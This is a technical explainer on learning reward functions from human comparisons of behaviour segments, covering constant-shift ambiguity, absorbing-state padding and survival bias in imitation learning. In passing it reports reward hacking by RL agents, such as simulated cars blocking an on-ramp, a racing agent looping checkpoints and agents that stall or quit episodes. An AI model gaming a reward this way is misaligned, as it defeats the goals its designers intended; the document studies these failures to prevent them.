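# How segment length, starting states and episode endings shape a reward learned from comparisons

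## Learning a reward from compared segments of behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot's body. A reward function assigns a number to each thing the agent does, and training looks for behaviour that makes the total as large as possible. An engineer usually writes this function by hand. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a computer instead fits it to people's choices. A rater watches pairs of short recordings of the agent and picks the better one in each pair. After hundreds or thousands of picks, a fitting procedure finds a reward function that would account for them.

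The learned reward depends on the raters' preferences and on how the engineer cuts the recordings: how long the segments are, whether both segments in a comparison start from the same situation, and whether they run to the end of the task. With some ways of cutting, the comparisons contain no information about whether the task should end quickly or continue indefinitely. An agent trained on the resulting reward may then stall or rush, even though the raters expressed no preference for either.

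Some tasks have a reward that is easy to write by hand. For a thermostat, Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the agent 1 point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Few tasks are this simple, and a hand-written reward can lead to behaviour its designer didn't want. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a traffic simulation whose reward is the mean speed of all vehicles. The trained cars blocked the on-ramp, so that traffic already on the highway could keep its speed while nobody else got on. The paper also mentions a racing agent that loops through the checkpoints for points and never finishes the race. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) includes the opposite failure, in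 which agents quit a game early to escape negative rewards. A reward learned from comparisons can also lead an agent to prolong a task or end it early.

A person can also convey a goal by demonstrating the task, leaving the computer to infer what they wanted. This requires someone who can do the task well, and Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Nobody can easily show a many-jointed robot with an inhuman body how to do a backflip, but most people can tell which of two attempts looks more like one.

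In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which describes the best-known version of the method, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare segments instead of scoring them because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. In their simulated robotics tasks, when a computer supplied both kinds of label without error, fitting to comparisons also worked much better than fitting to scores, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much. In Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better.

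### A corridor

We illustrate the terms with a toy task set in a long corridor of squares with a goal at one end. Each square is numbered by its distance $d$ from the goal. The agent can move toward the goal, move away from it, or stay put.

The *state* is the situation the agent is in, here just the number $d$. An *action* is something the agent can choose to do in that state. In each *step*, the agent takes an action, moves to the next state and receives a reward. In the corridor, the reward is always −1. An *episode* is one run of the task from a start state to its end. In the corridor, it ends when the agent reaches the goal. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state.

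Many tasks also have a *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. A reward $t$ steps in the future is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The corridor has no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), so a late reward counts as much as an early one.

The *state value* $V^*(s)$ is the total future reward to expect from state $s$ if the agent acts optimally from there on. From distance $d$ the best plan is to walk straight to the goal, which takes $d$ steps at a cost of 1 each, so

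$$V^*(d) = -d.$$

The *optimal advantage* $A^*(s,a)$ compares a single action with the best available one. It is the value of taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards, minus the value of the state. An optimal action scores zero and any other action scores below zero. In the corridor:

| Action at distance $d$ | Reward now | Value of the next state | Total | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
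| toward | −1 | $-(d-1)$ | $-d$ | 0 |
| stay | −1 | $-d$ | $-d-1$ | −1 |
| away | −1 | $-(d+1)$ | $-d-2$ | −2 |

Every step has the same negative reward, so the reward for a single step doesn't favour walking toward the goal. The agent has a reason to go there only because arriving stops the penalties, and a recording that ends before the goal doesn't show this.

### From choices to a reward

Training starts by recording the agent as it acts under its current policy. Software then cuts pairs of *segments* out of the recordings. A segment is a stretch of consecutive steps, and its length is the number of steps in it. A rater watches the two segments as short clips and gives one of four answers: the left one is better, the right one is better, they are about equal, or the rater can't tell.

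Next comes the fitting. The unknown reward function is a neural network $\hat r$ that takes a state and an action and puts out a number. Adding up these numbers over a segment $\sigma$ of length $L$ gives its *partial return*:

$$\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{L-1} \hat r(s_t, a_t).$$

To connect partial returns with choices, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the *partial-return model*, in which the probability of preferring one segment is a logistic function of the difference in partial return:

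$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2)\right)}}.$$

If the two sums are equal, the rater is predicted to be equally likely to choose either segment. If one sum is higher by 1, the rater has a 73% chance of choosing that segment, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. Statisticians call this formula the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Christiano and colleagues compare it to chess ratings, where the difference in Elo points between two players estimates how likely one is to beat the other. Only the difference between the sums matters, so adding the same number to the reward of every step (a constant shift) does not change the predictions, provided the two segments are equally long.

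The network's weights then move so as to make the choices that the raters actually made as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising the *cross-entropy loss*

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\,\sigma^2,\,\mu)} \Big[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\Big],$$

where the sum runs over all the labelled pairs. The label $\mu = (\mu_1, \mu_2)$ is $(1,0)$ if the rater chose the first segment, $(0,1)$ if they chose the second and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ for a tie. Pairs that the rater could not compare drop out of the data.

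Suppose that, partway through fitting in the corridor, $\hat r$ gives 0.5 to a step toward the goal and −0.5 to a step away. A rater compares two steps toward with two steps away. The partial returns are 1 and −1, a difference of 2, so the model gives an 88% probability that the rater chooses the segment that approaches the goal. The pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the rater does choose it and 2.13 if the rater chooses the other. Either way, a small adjustment that lowers the loss raises the fitted reward of the steps in the chosen segment and lowers that of the steps in the rejected one. A more surprising choice changes these rewards more, in proportion to the probability the model gave the rejected segment, which is 0.12 for the expected choice and 0.88 for the other.

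Each comparison pushes the predicted reward of every step in a segment by the same amount, so a single choice doesn't show which step was responsible for it. Working that out takes many comparisons of segments with different mixtures of steps. Even then, as *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, comparisons constrain only the ordering of segments and don't determine a unique reward for each step.

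Finally, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much of the fitted reward as it can. The improved agent produces new recordings, the software cuts new pairs of segments from them, and the process repeats. Gathering comparisons throughout training matters. When Christiano and colleagues gathered them only at the beginning, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and played rallies that repeated the same sequence endlessly.

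Kaufmann and colleagues trace the idea of learning from preferences to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011. The 2017 paper made this procedure standard in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks represent both policy and reward, and Lambert calls it the field's primary reference. Its raters were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and took three to five seconds over a typical pair. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were more mixed in seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. The method matched or beat training on the true reward in some games and fell well short in others. A one-legged simulated robot also learned to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward function, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

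Christiano and colleagues modified the formula to assume a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make mistakes at a steady rate even when one segment is much better than the other. Under the logistic curve alone, the error rate would approach zero as the difference in reward grew. They also made all episodes the same length, so that the timing of an episode's end could not reveal information about the task.

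The core method has hardly changed in nearly a decade. *UBP2* (2026), a method for choosing which comparisons to ask for, applies the same formula to pairs of equally long segments. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) reports that most work still assumes that a choice depends on the reward summed over a segment or a complete run.

### Where a segment starts and stops

Anyone using the procedure has to choose a segment length. Christiano and colleagues used clips of 1.5 seconds in robotics (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task) and about 1.7 seconds in Atari (25 steps). Some earlier researchers had shown raters whole runs. By using short clips instead, Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort. Short clips are easier to judge, but they show less. In their 2021 survey, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance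 for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues call the choice of length challenging and suggest that raters might adjust it themselves as they go.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, both segments begin in the same state, with the same goal and obstacle layout. This makes the comparison fair, since neither agent starts with an advantage. It also requires resetting the environment to a chosen state, which, as Assmus and colleagues note, isn't always possible. Christiano and colleagues didn't assume they could do this, so their segments generally began in different states, which they conceded makes a rater's choice harder to interpret.

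The remaining decision is whether segments stop in the middle of an episode or reach its end. A two-second clip from the middle of a long game almost never shows the end. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared complete runs instead, accepting that this makes it harder to tell which steps deserve the credit. If only one of the two segments reaches the goal, comparing them requires a rule for what reward the finished agent collects while the other is still going. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) sets that reward to zero forever, unless the task specifies otherwise.

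How much any of this matters depends on what a rater's choice means, and there are three readings of it in play:

- Summed reward: the rater prefers the segment in which more reward accrues.
- Decision quality: the rater prefers the segment whose actions fall less far short of the best ones available, a shortfall known as segment regret.
- Whole episode: the rater judges a complete run, from its start to its end.

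The instructions to raters can favour judging by summed reward or by decision quality. Christiano and colleagues told raters to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw, which leans toward summed reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) make the main case for decision quality in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and on how the interface presents the question. They also find that the two measures give identical preference probabilities if actions have predictable results and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the episode.

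Elsewhere, summed reward and decision quality can differ within a few steps. Two agents might start at distance 5 in the corridor and take two steps each, one walking toward the goal to distance 3 and the other walking away to distance 7. Both have a summed reward of -2, so a rater judging by summed reward has no reason to prefer either. Judged by decision quality, the first agent gave up nothing and the second gave up 4. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) use the same figures in an example in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, and they expect most readers to prefer the agent that walked toward the goal.

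## Why equal-length segments cannot say how long an episode should last

Under the partial-return model, adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change any prediction about segments of equal length. In the corridor, this can turn the penalty for each step into a bonus, which leaves the agent no reason to reach the goal. Comparisons of equally long segments therefore can't show whether the agent should finish. Knox and colleagues make this argument in their 2022 paper.

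### The constant cancels

Take any reward function $r$ and add a number $c$ to the reward of every step. Over a segment of length $L$, the partial return changes by $c$ once per step:

$$R'(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\big(r(s_t,a_t)+c\big) = R(\sigma) + cL.$$

Both segments in the comparison have length $L$, so

$$R'(\sigma^1) - R'(\sigma^2) = R(\sigma^1) + cL - R(\sigma^2) - cL = R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^2).$$

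The old and new rewards therefore give every possible label the same probability. They have the same cross-entropy loss on any set of labels, so collecting more comparisons would not distinguish between them.

Discounting doesn't help. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the shift adds

$$c\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{L-1}) = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^L}{1-\gamma}$$

to each partial return. For a 25-step clip with $\gamma = 0.99$ that comes to about $22.2c$ instead of $25c$, but it is the same amount for both segments and it cancels as before.

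### When the shift changes the best policy

Let $T$ be the number of steps in an episode. Without discounting, the shift changes a policy's expected return from $\mathbb{E}[R]$ to

$$\mathbb{E}[R] + c\,\mathbb{E}[T].$$

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step does not change the ranking of policies if every episode lasts 1,000 steps, because every policy's return changes by $1000c$. The ranking also stays the same in a discounted task that never ends, where every policy's return changes by $c/(1-\gamma)$.

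In a variable-horizon task, $T$ depends on what the agent does, so a positive $c$ rewards the agent for prolonging the episode and a negative $c$ penalizes each extra step. The agent receives no reward after an episode ends, which is equivalent to receiving zero, so whether another step is worth taking depends on whether its reward is positive or negative.

In the corridor, the true reward is −1 per step, and a shift of $c = 2$ makes it +1. Any two-step segment that stops before the goal has a partial return of −2 under the first reward and +2 under the second. Two such segments therefore tie under either reward, and the model gives each a probability of 1/2 of being preferred. But the best policies differ. From distance 5, the best policy under the first reward walks straight to the goal, for a return of −5. Under the second, walking to the goal gives a return of 5 and standing still for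 a thousand steps gives 1,000, so the best policy never reaches the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns under the second reward are 4.9 for walking to the goal and 100 for never reaching it.

A learned reward can make an agent avoid the goal even when raters see the goal and like it. Suppose the true reward is +10 for the final step, onto the goal, and −1 for every other step, and some segments end with that final step. With enough comparisons, the fitted reward can recover the difference of 11. Adding 2 to every reward preserves this difference, but arriving is now worth +12 and every other step +1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent standing next to the goal will pace forever, because pacing gives a discounted total of 100, while stepping onto the goal gives 12 and ends the episode.

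A downward shift causes the opposite problem in a survival task. Suppose a robot receives 1 for each step it stands tall and 0.5 for each step it stands bent, until it falls and the episode ends. Two tall steps total 2 and two bent steps total 1, so a rater who follows the model picks the tall segment 73% of the time. Subtracting 2 from every reward changes the totals to −2 and −3. The difference is still 1, so the rater picks the tall segment just as often. But the agent now loses at least 1 point for each step on its feet, so it does best to fall as soon as it can.

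In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues give a general rule for undiscounted tasks in which actions have predictable results. The rule depends on the total reward of each *loop*, a stretch of behaviour that begins and ends in the same state. If some loop has a positive total, the agent can repeat it forever, and an optimal policy never ends the episode. If every loop has a negative total, an optimal policy ends it. A shift adds $c$ to a loop's total for each step in the loop, so a large enough shift in either direction determines whether an optimal policy ends the episode. In the corridor, standing still is a one-step loop with a total of −1, and any $c$ above 1 makes that total positive.

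Knox and colleagues call a preference model *identifiable* if an unlimited number of labels from it would be enough to recover the optimal behaviour. The partial-return model is not identifiable in variable-horizon tasks. Noise in the labels doesn't change this, because the two rewards assign the same probabilities to the labels with or without it.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for reward learning, includes one that in effect tests this directly. The agent can move between two states until ten steps are up, or move to a third state and end the episode early. Every step earns +1 in one version and −1 in the other. A computer labelled comparisons between equally long segments according to the true reward, and a learner of the kind Christiano and colleagues introduced tried to recover that reward from the labels. Within each version all segments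 had the same total reward, so the labels carried no information and the learner kept the random reward it started with. Some of its 15 runs matched an expert, and others did no better than random actions. This is an extreme case, since most tasks have better and worse steps for the comparisons to tell apart. It isolates the one thing equal-length comparisons leave open in every task, which is the constant added to each step's reward.

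### Four premises and their remedies

The argument needs four premises:

1. Raters choose by summed reward.
2. The two segments in each comparison are equally long.
3. Episodes from the same state can last different numbers of steps.
4. Nothing apart from the comparisons fixes the zero point of the reward.

Without any one of them the conclusion no longer follows, and each has its own remedy.

If raters judge the quality of decisions, a shift that changes which actions are best also changes the labels, because it changes which segments fall short of the best. In the corridor, such a rater prefers two steps toward the goal to two steps away from it, which rules out a reward of +1 per step. This remedy works only to the extent that people judge this way or can be trained to.

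When two segments have different lengths, the difference between their total rewards includes the term $c(L_1 - L_2)$, so the labels provide information about $c$. This happens when raters compare whole episodes that took different amounts of time.

Another option is to remove variable-length episodes, as Christiano and colleagues did. Their simulated robots normally restart after a fall. The researchers replaced that rule with a penalty for leaving the permitted range of positions, and the agent had to learn about the penalty from the comparisons. In the Atari games, they hid lost lives and game endings from the agent, so that it experienced one continuous game. They did this so that endings would not reveal the task. Knox and colleagues know of no earlier paper that justified a fixed length as a way to resolve the ambiguity of the zero point, but they suspect that the ambiguity partly explains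 why the practice is so common.

The remaining option is to set the reward's zero point by hand, for example by letting segments run past the end of an episode and setting the reward there to zero. This adds an assumption about the task that the raters never expressed.

### Where the zero ends up by default

An agent can't train on a reward whose zero point is undetermined, so if nobody chooses one, some detail of the method sets it. Knox and colleagues list three such details from earlier papers: normalisation, tanh outputs and L2 regularisation. They point out that those papers don't discuss the assumptions about the task behind these choices.

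*Normalisation* shifts the learned rewards so that they average zero. Christiano and colleagues did this because their comparisons did not determine the rewards' overall level. A typical step then has a reward near zero, a better step has a positive reward and a worse step has a negative one. In their experiments the shift could not change which policy was best, because all episodes had the same length.

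*L2 regularisation* adds a penalty on large values to the loss. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, apply it to the rewards implied by their agent's value estimates. They had noticed that the preference model is indifferent to a shift while the value estimates are not, so that the estimates could climb without ever settling. The penalty gives the problem a unique solution. To see which one, consider steps with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$ and look for the shift that makes $\sum_i (r_i + c)^2$ smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

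$$c = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n r_i,$$

which is minus the average reward. Among all the shifted versions of a reward, the penalty thus favours the one with an average of zero, just as normalisation does. It also shrinks the differences between steps, which normalisation need not do.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a method for learning from fewer comparisons, passes the output of its reward network through *tanh*, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. This limits how far the rewards can shift, but doesn't necessarily determine where zero falls among them. If the best and worst steps differ by 0.4 in reward, rewards of 0.9 and 0.5 fit the comparisons as well as −0.5 and −0.9. Whether a typical step's reward is positive or negative then depends largely on the network's random starting weights. Tanh fixes the position of zero only when the fitted rewards span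 nearly the whole range, with the best steps close to 1 and the worst close to −1.

Centring rewards so that they average zero is wrong for both of the tasks above. If the robot spends half its steps tall and half bent, centring turns rewards of 1 and 0.5 into 0.25 and −0.25. A robot that has learned to stand tall will carry on, but one that can so far manage only a bent posture gets a higher return by falling. If half the steps in the corridor are on smooth floor, at −1 each, and half on rough floor, at −2, centring gives 0.5 and −0.5, and the agent can collect positive reward forever by walking up and down the smooth part.

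Every step's reward should be negative in the corridor and positive in the robot's task. A reward that averages zero cannot meet either requirement. If all steps are equally good, centring makes every reward zero, and the agent has no reason to finish or to continue.

### Survival and termination bias in imitation learning

Researchers who train agents from demonstrations had met the same problem a few years earlier. In *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), a network called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's steps from the agent's. Its output $D$ is between 0 and 1, and a high $D$ means that a step looks like the expert's. The agent's reward for a step rises with $D$, and two formulas for it were common. The first, $-\log(1-D)$, is always positive and the second, $\log D$, is always negative, while the reward after an episode ends is zero.

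Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, traced the bias to that implicit zero. They compared an expert that reaches a goal in two steps with an agent that steps back once before reaching it. Under the always-positive reward, their figures give about 0.77 for the expert's route and 1.06 for the detour, even though the backward step itself receives zero reward. They also trained a simulated one-legged hopping robot using a discriminator fixed at 0.5, which had not been trained on any demonstrations and gave every step the same positive reward. The robot reached about a third of the expert's score. Its task rewards staying upright, so a constant positive reward already encouraged much of the right behaviour.

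Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, named the two effects survival bias and termination bias. Their calculation for survival bias assumes a perfect discriminator that gives $R$ for an expert action and 0 for any other. One step before the goal, the agent can finish and collect $R$, or alternate wrong and right actions without ever finishing, for a total of

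$$\gamma R + \gamma^3 R + \gamma^5 R + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\,R.$$

Looping pays better whenever $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.618, and practical discount factors are close to 1.

They then tested agents in five small grid worlds. With the always-positive reward, episodes ran to the time limit in all five, and agents completed the task in 3% of runs in the easiest world and never in the other four. With the always-negative reward, agents succeeded in every run in the two worlds where reaching the goal was the only way to end an episode. In the easiest world, they did so even with a constant penalty and no trained discriminator, because the task only required ending the episode quickly.

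The other three worlds also had wrong endings, such as opening a door of the wrong colour or stepping into lava. In these worlds, the always-negative reward still led to success in 83% to 93% of runs, compared with 91% to 97% for a reward that could take either sign. Each figure is based on 60 runs from three training seeds, so most of these gaps amount to only a few runs. The experiment is strong evidence for survival bias but much weaker evidence for termination bias.

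A reward that can take either sign, which Jena and colleagues recommend, doesn't guarantee the right episode length either. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's clumsy steps from the expert's, so such a reward starts out mostly negative and agents learn to end episodes early. Their remedy was to also learn a reward for the state after the episode ends, based on whether the expert's episodes reached it. Jena and colleagues object that this treats all endings alike. In a world with four doors, where only the red one counted as success, their version of Kostrikov and colleagues' method succeeded in 26% of runs. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) repeats the diagnosis and adds that the remedy turns a finite task into an infinite one and requires changes to the environment's software.

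The direction of the bias can vary between implementations of the same algorithm. On the two mirror-image tasks in *DERAIL*, two implementations of GAIL matched the expert when every step earned +1 and did worse than random actions when every step earned −1. A third implementation did the reverse. Anyone who tested only one task would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which implementation was better.

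For this reason, the documentation of imitation, an open-source library of reward-learning and imitation algorithms, warns against variable-horizon tasks. In two standard test problems, the episode ends when a car succeeds in driving up a hill or when a cart fails to keep a pole balanced. A learner can solve either problem by getting only the sign of the reward right. The documentation adds that correcting the bias only lets every algorithm exploit the information in the ending equally well. *imitation* (2022), the paper that presents the library, also advises against using such tasks for evaluation. By default, the software stops with an error when a user tries to train GAIL or a preference-comparison learner on episodes of varying length. Users can switch the check off, which the documentation says may be reasonable when the ending reveals little about the task, as when a robot has to solve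 a Rubik's cube and the episode ends if the robot falls over.

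## Segments that reach the end of an episode

Comparisons between equally long segments don't determine the zero point of the reward, because both segments contain the same number of rewarded steps. An engineer can set the zero point by letting some segments run past the end of an episode. When the agent reaches the goal, the software fills the segment's remaining steps with an *absorbing state*, an imagined state in which nothing more happens, and the engineer fixes the reward there at zero. Knox and colleagues propose this method in their 2022 paper and call it a stopgap.

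### Padding with zeros

In one two-step segment from the corridor, the agent starts next to the goal, reaches it in a single step and spends the second step in the absorbing state, for a partial return of −1 + 0 = −1. In another, the agent walks from distance 5 to distance 3, for a partial return of −2. The partial-return model predicts that a rater picks the first segment 73% of the time. If each move earned +1 instead of −1, the partial returns would be 1 and 2, and the prediction would be 27%. Without padding, no label could distinguish the two rewards.

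The labels also carry the size of the step reward. Call it $x$. The finishing segment sums to $x$ and the other to $2x$, so the model's probability for the finishing segment is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{x}}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad x = -\ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

If raters pick the finishing segment 73% of the time, the estimate of $x$ is −1. If they pick it every time, the labels show only that $x$ is negative.

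A constant shift $c$ adds $c$ for each real step, so it changes the prediction only if the two segments contain different numbers of real steps. A segment that reaches an ending therefore doesn't always help. If it reaches the goal on its last step, it has no padding, and the shift still cancels in a comparison with two ordinary steps.

Comparisons put steps in order, and fixing the reward of any one step at zero would in principle determine which of the others have positive rewards and which have negative ones. But setting the reward for walking on smooth floor to zero, for example, would add an assumption about the task that is probably false. Knox and colleagues chose the absorbing state because they expected an assumption about the time after the episode ends to do less harm.

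Even with padded segments in the data, labels from raters who never make mistakes can fit two rewards that have different best policies. Knox and colleagues show how to construct tasks where this happens. In one such task, a van can either roll into a ditch at once, which loses 5 points and ends the episode, or drive three steps to its depot. If each step loses 1 point, driving loses 3 in total and is the better choice. If each step loses 2 points, driving loses 6 and the ditch is better. Yet both rewards rank every pair of two-step segments in the same order. For example, two steps on the road score −2 or −4, and both beat the padded ditch segment's −5. Only the rate at which raters contradict themselves could reveal which reward is right.

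### The test on human choices

A failed experiment led Knox and colleagues to this repair. They had people compare three-step clips of a delivery van on a grid map. The van earns 50 points at its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep, and either event ends the episode. Most moves cost 1 or 2 points. In the first 1,437 comparisons, the two segments always had the same number of steps before any ending. A partial-return reward fitted to these choices produced a policy that did worse than random driving.

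The researchers then gathered a second round of comparisons solely to help the partial-return model, the rival of the one they were proposing. They took a segment whose last step ended the episode and paired it with two shifted versions of itself. One version dropped the first step and added a step in the absorbing state at the end, and the other dropped the first two steps and added two. In the corridor, if the original segment walks from distance 3 to the goal, its partial return is −3, and the shifted versions have partial returns of −2 and −1. The steps that both segments share cancel, so the difference between the partial returns is exactly the reward of the dropped steps. The label therefore depends on whether that reward is positive or negative.

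They also added pairs in which one segment reached an ending on its last step and the other did not. Both additions were educated guesses. The researchers only later worked out why the first round had not revealed a constant shift.

The researchers scale policy scores so that 0 matches random driving and 1 is optimal. With all 1,812 comparisons, both the partial-return model and the regret model, which treats choices as judgements of decision quality, led to near-optimal driving. Without the early-terminating pairs, the partial-return model scored −12.7 and the regret model 0.999. Removing the rest of the second round as well left the partial-return score at −12.7. The other new pairs had therefore not improved it, as expected from the algebra, because a shift cancels in them.

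A score of −12.7 almost certainly means that the van never stopped driving. An optimal van earns less than 50 points per episode, so the score probably corresponds to several hundred points below random driving. A collision loses 50 points and ends the episode, so the van could lose that much only by wasting hundreds of moves. The exact figure means little because it depends on the discount factor used in the evaluation. Without discounting, an endless drive has a return of minus infinity, so Knox and colleagues applied a factor of 0.999, at which driving forever at −1 per step loses 1,000 points. A factor closer to 1 would have made the score worse. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) uses the same factor in the same delivery domain, for the same reason.

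The failure occurred on a single map, and people may not choose by summed reward, so it could have had more than one cause. To separate the causes, Knox and colleagues generated 100 random grid worlds and had a computer label three-step segments exactly as the partial-return model assumes. The model still found near-optimal policies less often when the data contained no segments that terminated early. The regret model, trained on labels that matched its own assumptions, did about equally well with and without them. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each condition on other worlds. The partial-return model would therefore do worse without early endings even if raters always judged by summed reward.

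### What a rater thinks happens afterwards

Setting the reward to zero after an episode ends adds an assumption to the data that no rater expressed, an objection Knox and colleagues raise themselves. If finishing frees the agent for other useful work, a rater may value the time after the end and choose between segments accordingly.

Suppose a rater credits each step after the goal with a value $v$. In the corridor, this rater compares $-1+v$ with $-2$, a difference of $1+v$. Because the fitting procedure has to hold the absorbing state at zero, the whole difference goes into the reward for walking, which becomes $-1-v$ per step. Every other step's reward also drops by $v$, so the constant shift returns, and its size depends on the value the rater imagines for steps after the goal.

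Such a shift can change which route is best. Suppose the agent can reach the goal in five steps over smooth floor, with a reward of −1 per step, or in three steps over rough floor, with a reward of −2 per step. The smooth route is better, with a total of −5 against −6. With $v=1$, the fitted totals are −10 for the smooth route and −9 for the rough one, so the agent takes the rough route.

Whether the hurry is a mistake depends on what really follows. For an episode that ends after $T$ steps,

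$$\sum_{t<T}\gamma^t r_t + \sum_{t\ge T}\gamma^t v \;=\; \sum_{t<T}\gamma^t (r_t - v) + \frac{v}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the agent's total if every step after the end is worth $v$. The right side is the total under the fitted reward, plus a constant that is the same for every policy. An agent trained on the fitted reward therefore behaves as if it would collect $v$ forever after finishing. That is correct for a van that goes straight on to another delivery. If the van will sit in a depot overnight, the rater's assumption makes it rush without any benefit. The value $v$ can also be negative. A rater who finds it painful to watch a fallen robot lie on the ground gives the time after a fall a negative value, which raises the fitted reward of every step the robot spends on its feet.

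For imitation learning, Kostrikov and colleagues proposed learning the absorbing state's reward instead of setting it to zero. Only $r_t - v$ matters in the equation, so doing this with comparisons would not change the best policy, as long as every ending leads to the same absorbing state and the agent keeps collecting that state's reward.

Neither version works if different endings should have different values. For example, making a delivery may deserve a higher value than hitting a sheep, because it leaves the van free for another job. The fitting procedure can put some of that difference into the reward for the final step, but the right amount depends on how many padded steps the rater happened to see.

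The delivery study's setup favoured the zero assumption, because its participants had learned to treat the task as maximising the van's earnings in dollars and had played practice episodes that stopped at an ending. Untrained raters might make different assumptions about what follows an ending. If raters judge decisions, padding reduces the bias toward or against ending but, as Knox and colleagues found in 2023, does not remove it.

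### Making every episode equally long

The other repair makes every episode last the same number of steps. In a corridor with 20-step episodes, an agent that arrives early stays on the goal square until the episode ends. An agent that starts 5 steps away and walks straight to the goal gets −1 for five steps and 0 for fifteen, a return of −5, while one that never arrives gets −20. Adding 2 to every reward changes these returns to 35 and 20, but the gap is still 15, so the agent still walks to the goal. Raters can see clips of an agent that has already arrived, so their choices, rather than an engineer's assumption, determine the reward for having finished.

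Christiano and colleagues had a different reason for fixing the length of their episodes, which was to keep endings from revealing information about the task. If an episode ends when a robot falls, the robot learns to stay on its feet from any positive reward, even a meaningless one.

Hiding the endings in the researchers' Atari games means that losing only moves the agent to the start of another game, which might even be better than staying in a hopeless position. When a computer supplied the labels, the researchers had it count each ending as a penalty in every game except Pong. The size of that penalty has much the same role as the zero in padding, since it determines how hard the agent should try to avoid an ending.

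The documentation of the imitation library warns against episodes of varying length. It says that most tasks with such episodes are easy to convert to a fixed length, and that a sister project called seals offers fixed-length versions of many simulated robotics tasks. It also acknowledges that early endings speed up training by removing stretches in which the outcome is already settled. A robot that falls at step 50 of a 1,000-step episode may spend the other 950 on the floor, where its actions hardly matter. The library's check for varying lengths exempts methods that copy an expert's actions one at a time, because these don't process episodes as a whole and so can't exploit how they end.

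Fixing the episode length also introduces an assumption. If episodes in the corridor last four steps, an agent that starts at distance 5 gets −4 whatever it does and has no reason to walk. Knox and colleagues observe that their padding also fixes the horizon, at infinite length. They advise researchers who force any other length to explain how that length biases the choice of best policy.

### A time limit is not an ending

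Padding makes sense only if the task itself ended the episode, but many recordings stop because a time limit ran out. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning tasks, calls the first case *termination* and the second *truncation*. Termination depends on the state the agent has reached, and no further reward is available afterwards. Truncation depends on the clock, so the agent could have carried on. In the paper's example, a racing car should optimise for exactly the set number of laps if the race terminates after them, but should drive as though the race continued if only the recording stops there.

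When a time limit cuts off a survival episode, padding it with zeros makes the cut-off look like a death in the data. For example, a robot might earn 1 for each step it stands upright, with one segment containing an upright step followed by padding and another containing two upright steps. If the robot in the first segment fell, the sums are 1 and 2, and raters pick the longer survival 73% of the time. If time ran out instead, the robot is upright in everything the raters see, so they have no reason to prefer either segment. With $x$ as the fitted reward for standing, the sums are $x + 0$ and $2x$, which tie only if $x$ is zero. When half the padded segments are falls and half are time-outs, raters pick the two upright steps about 62% of the time, and the fitted reward for standing drops from 1 to 0.47. If all the padded segments are time-outs, it drops to zero.

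The error would grow as the robot improved, because it would go from usually falling before the time limit to usually still standing when time ran out. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) reports the same shift in ordinary reinforcement learning, where some agents started well and then stalled as they hit the time limit more often. For comparisons, it is safest to pad only after a termination and to discard any segment that would run past a time limit. The software must then record why each episode stopped.

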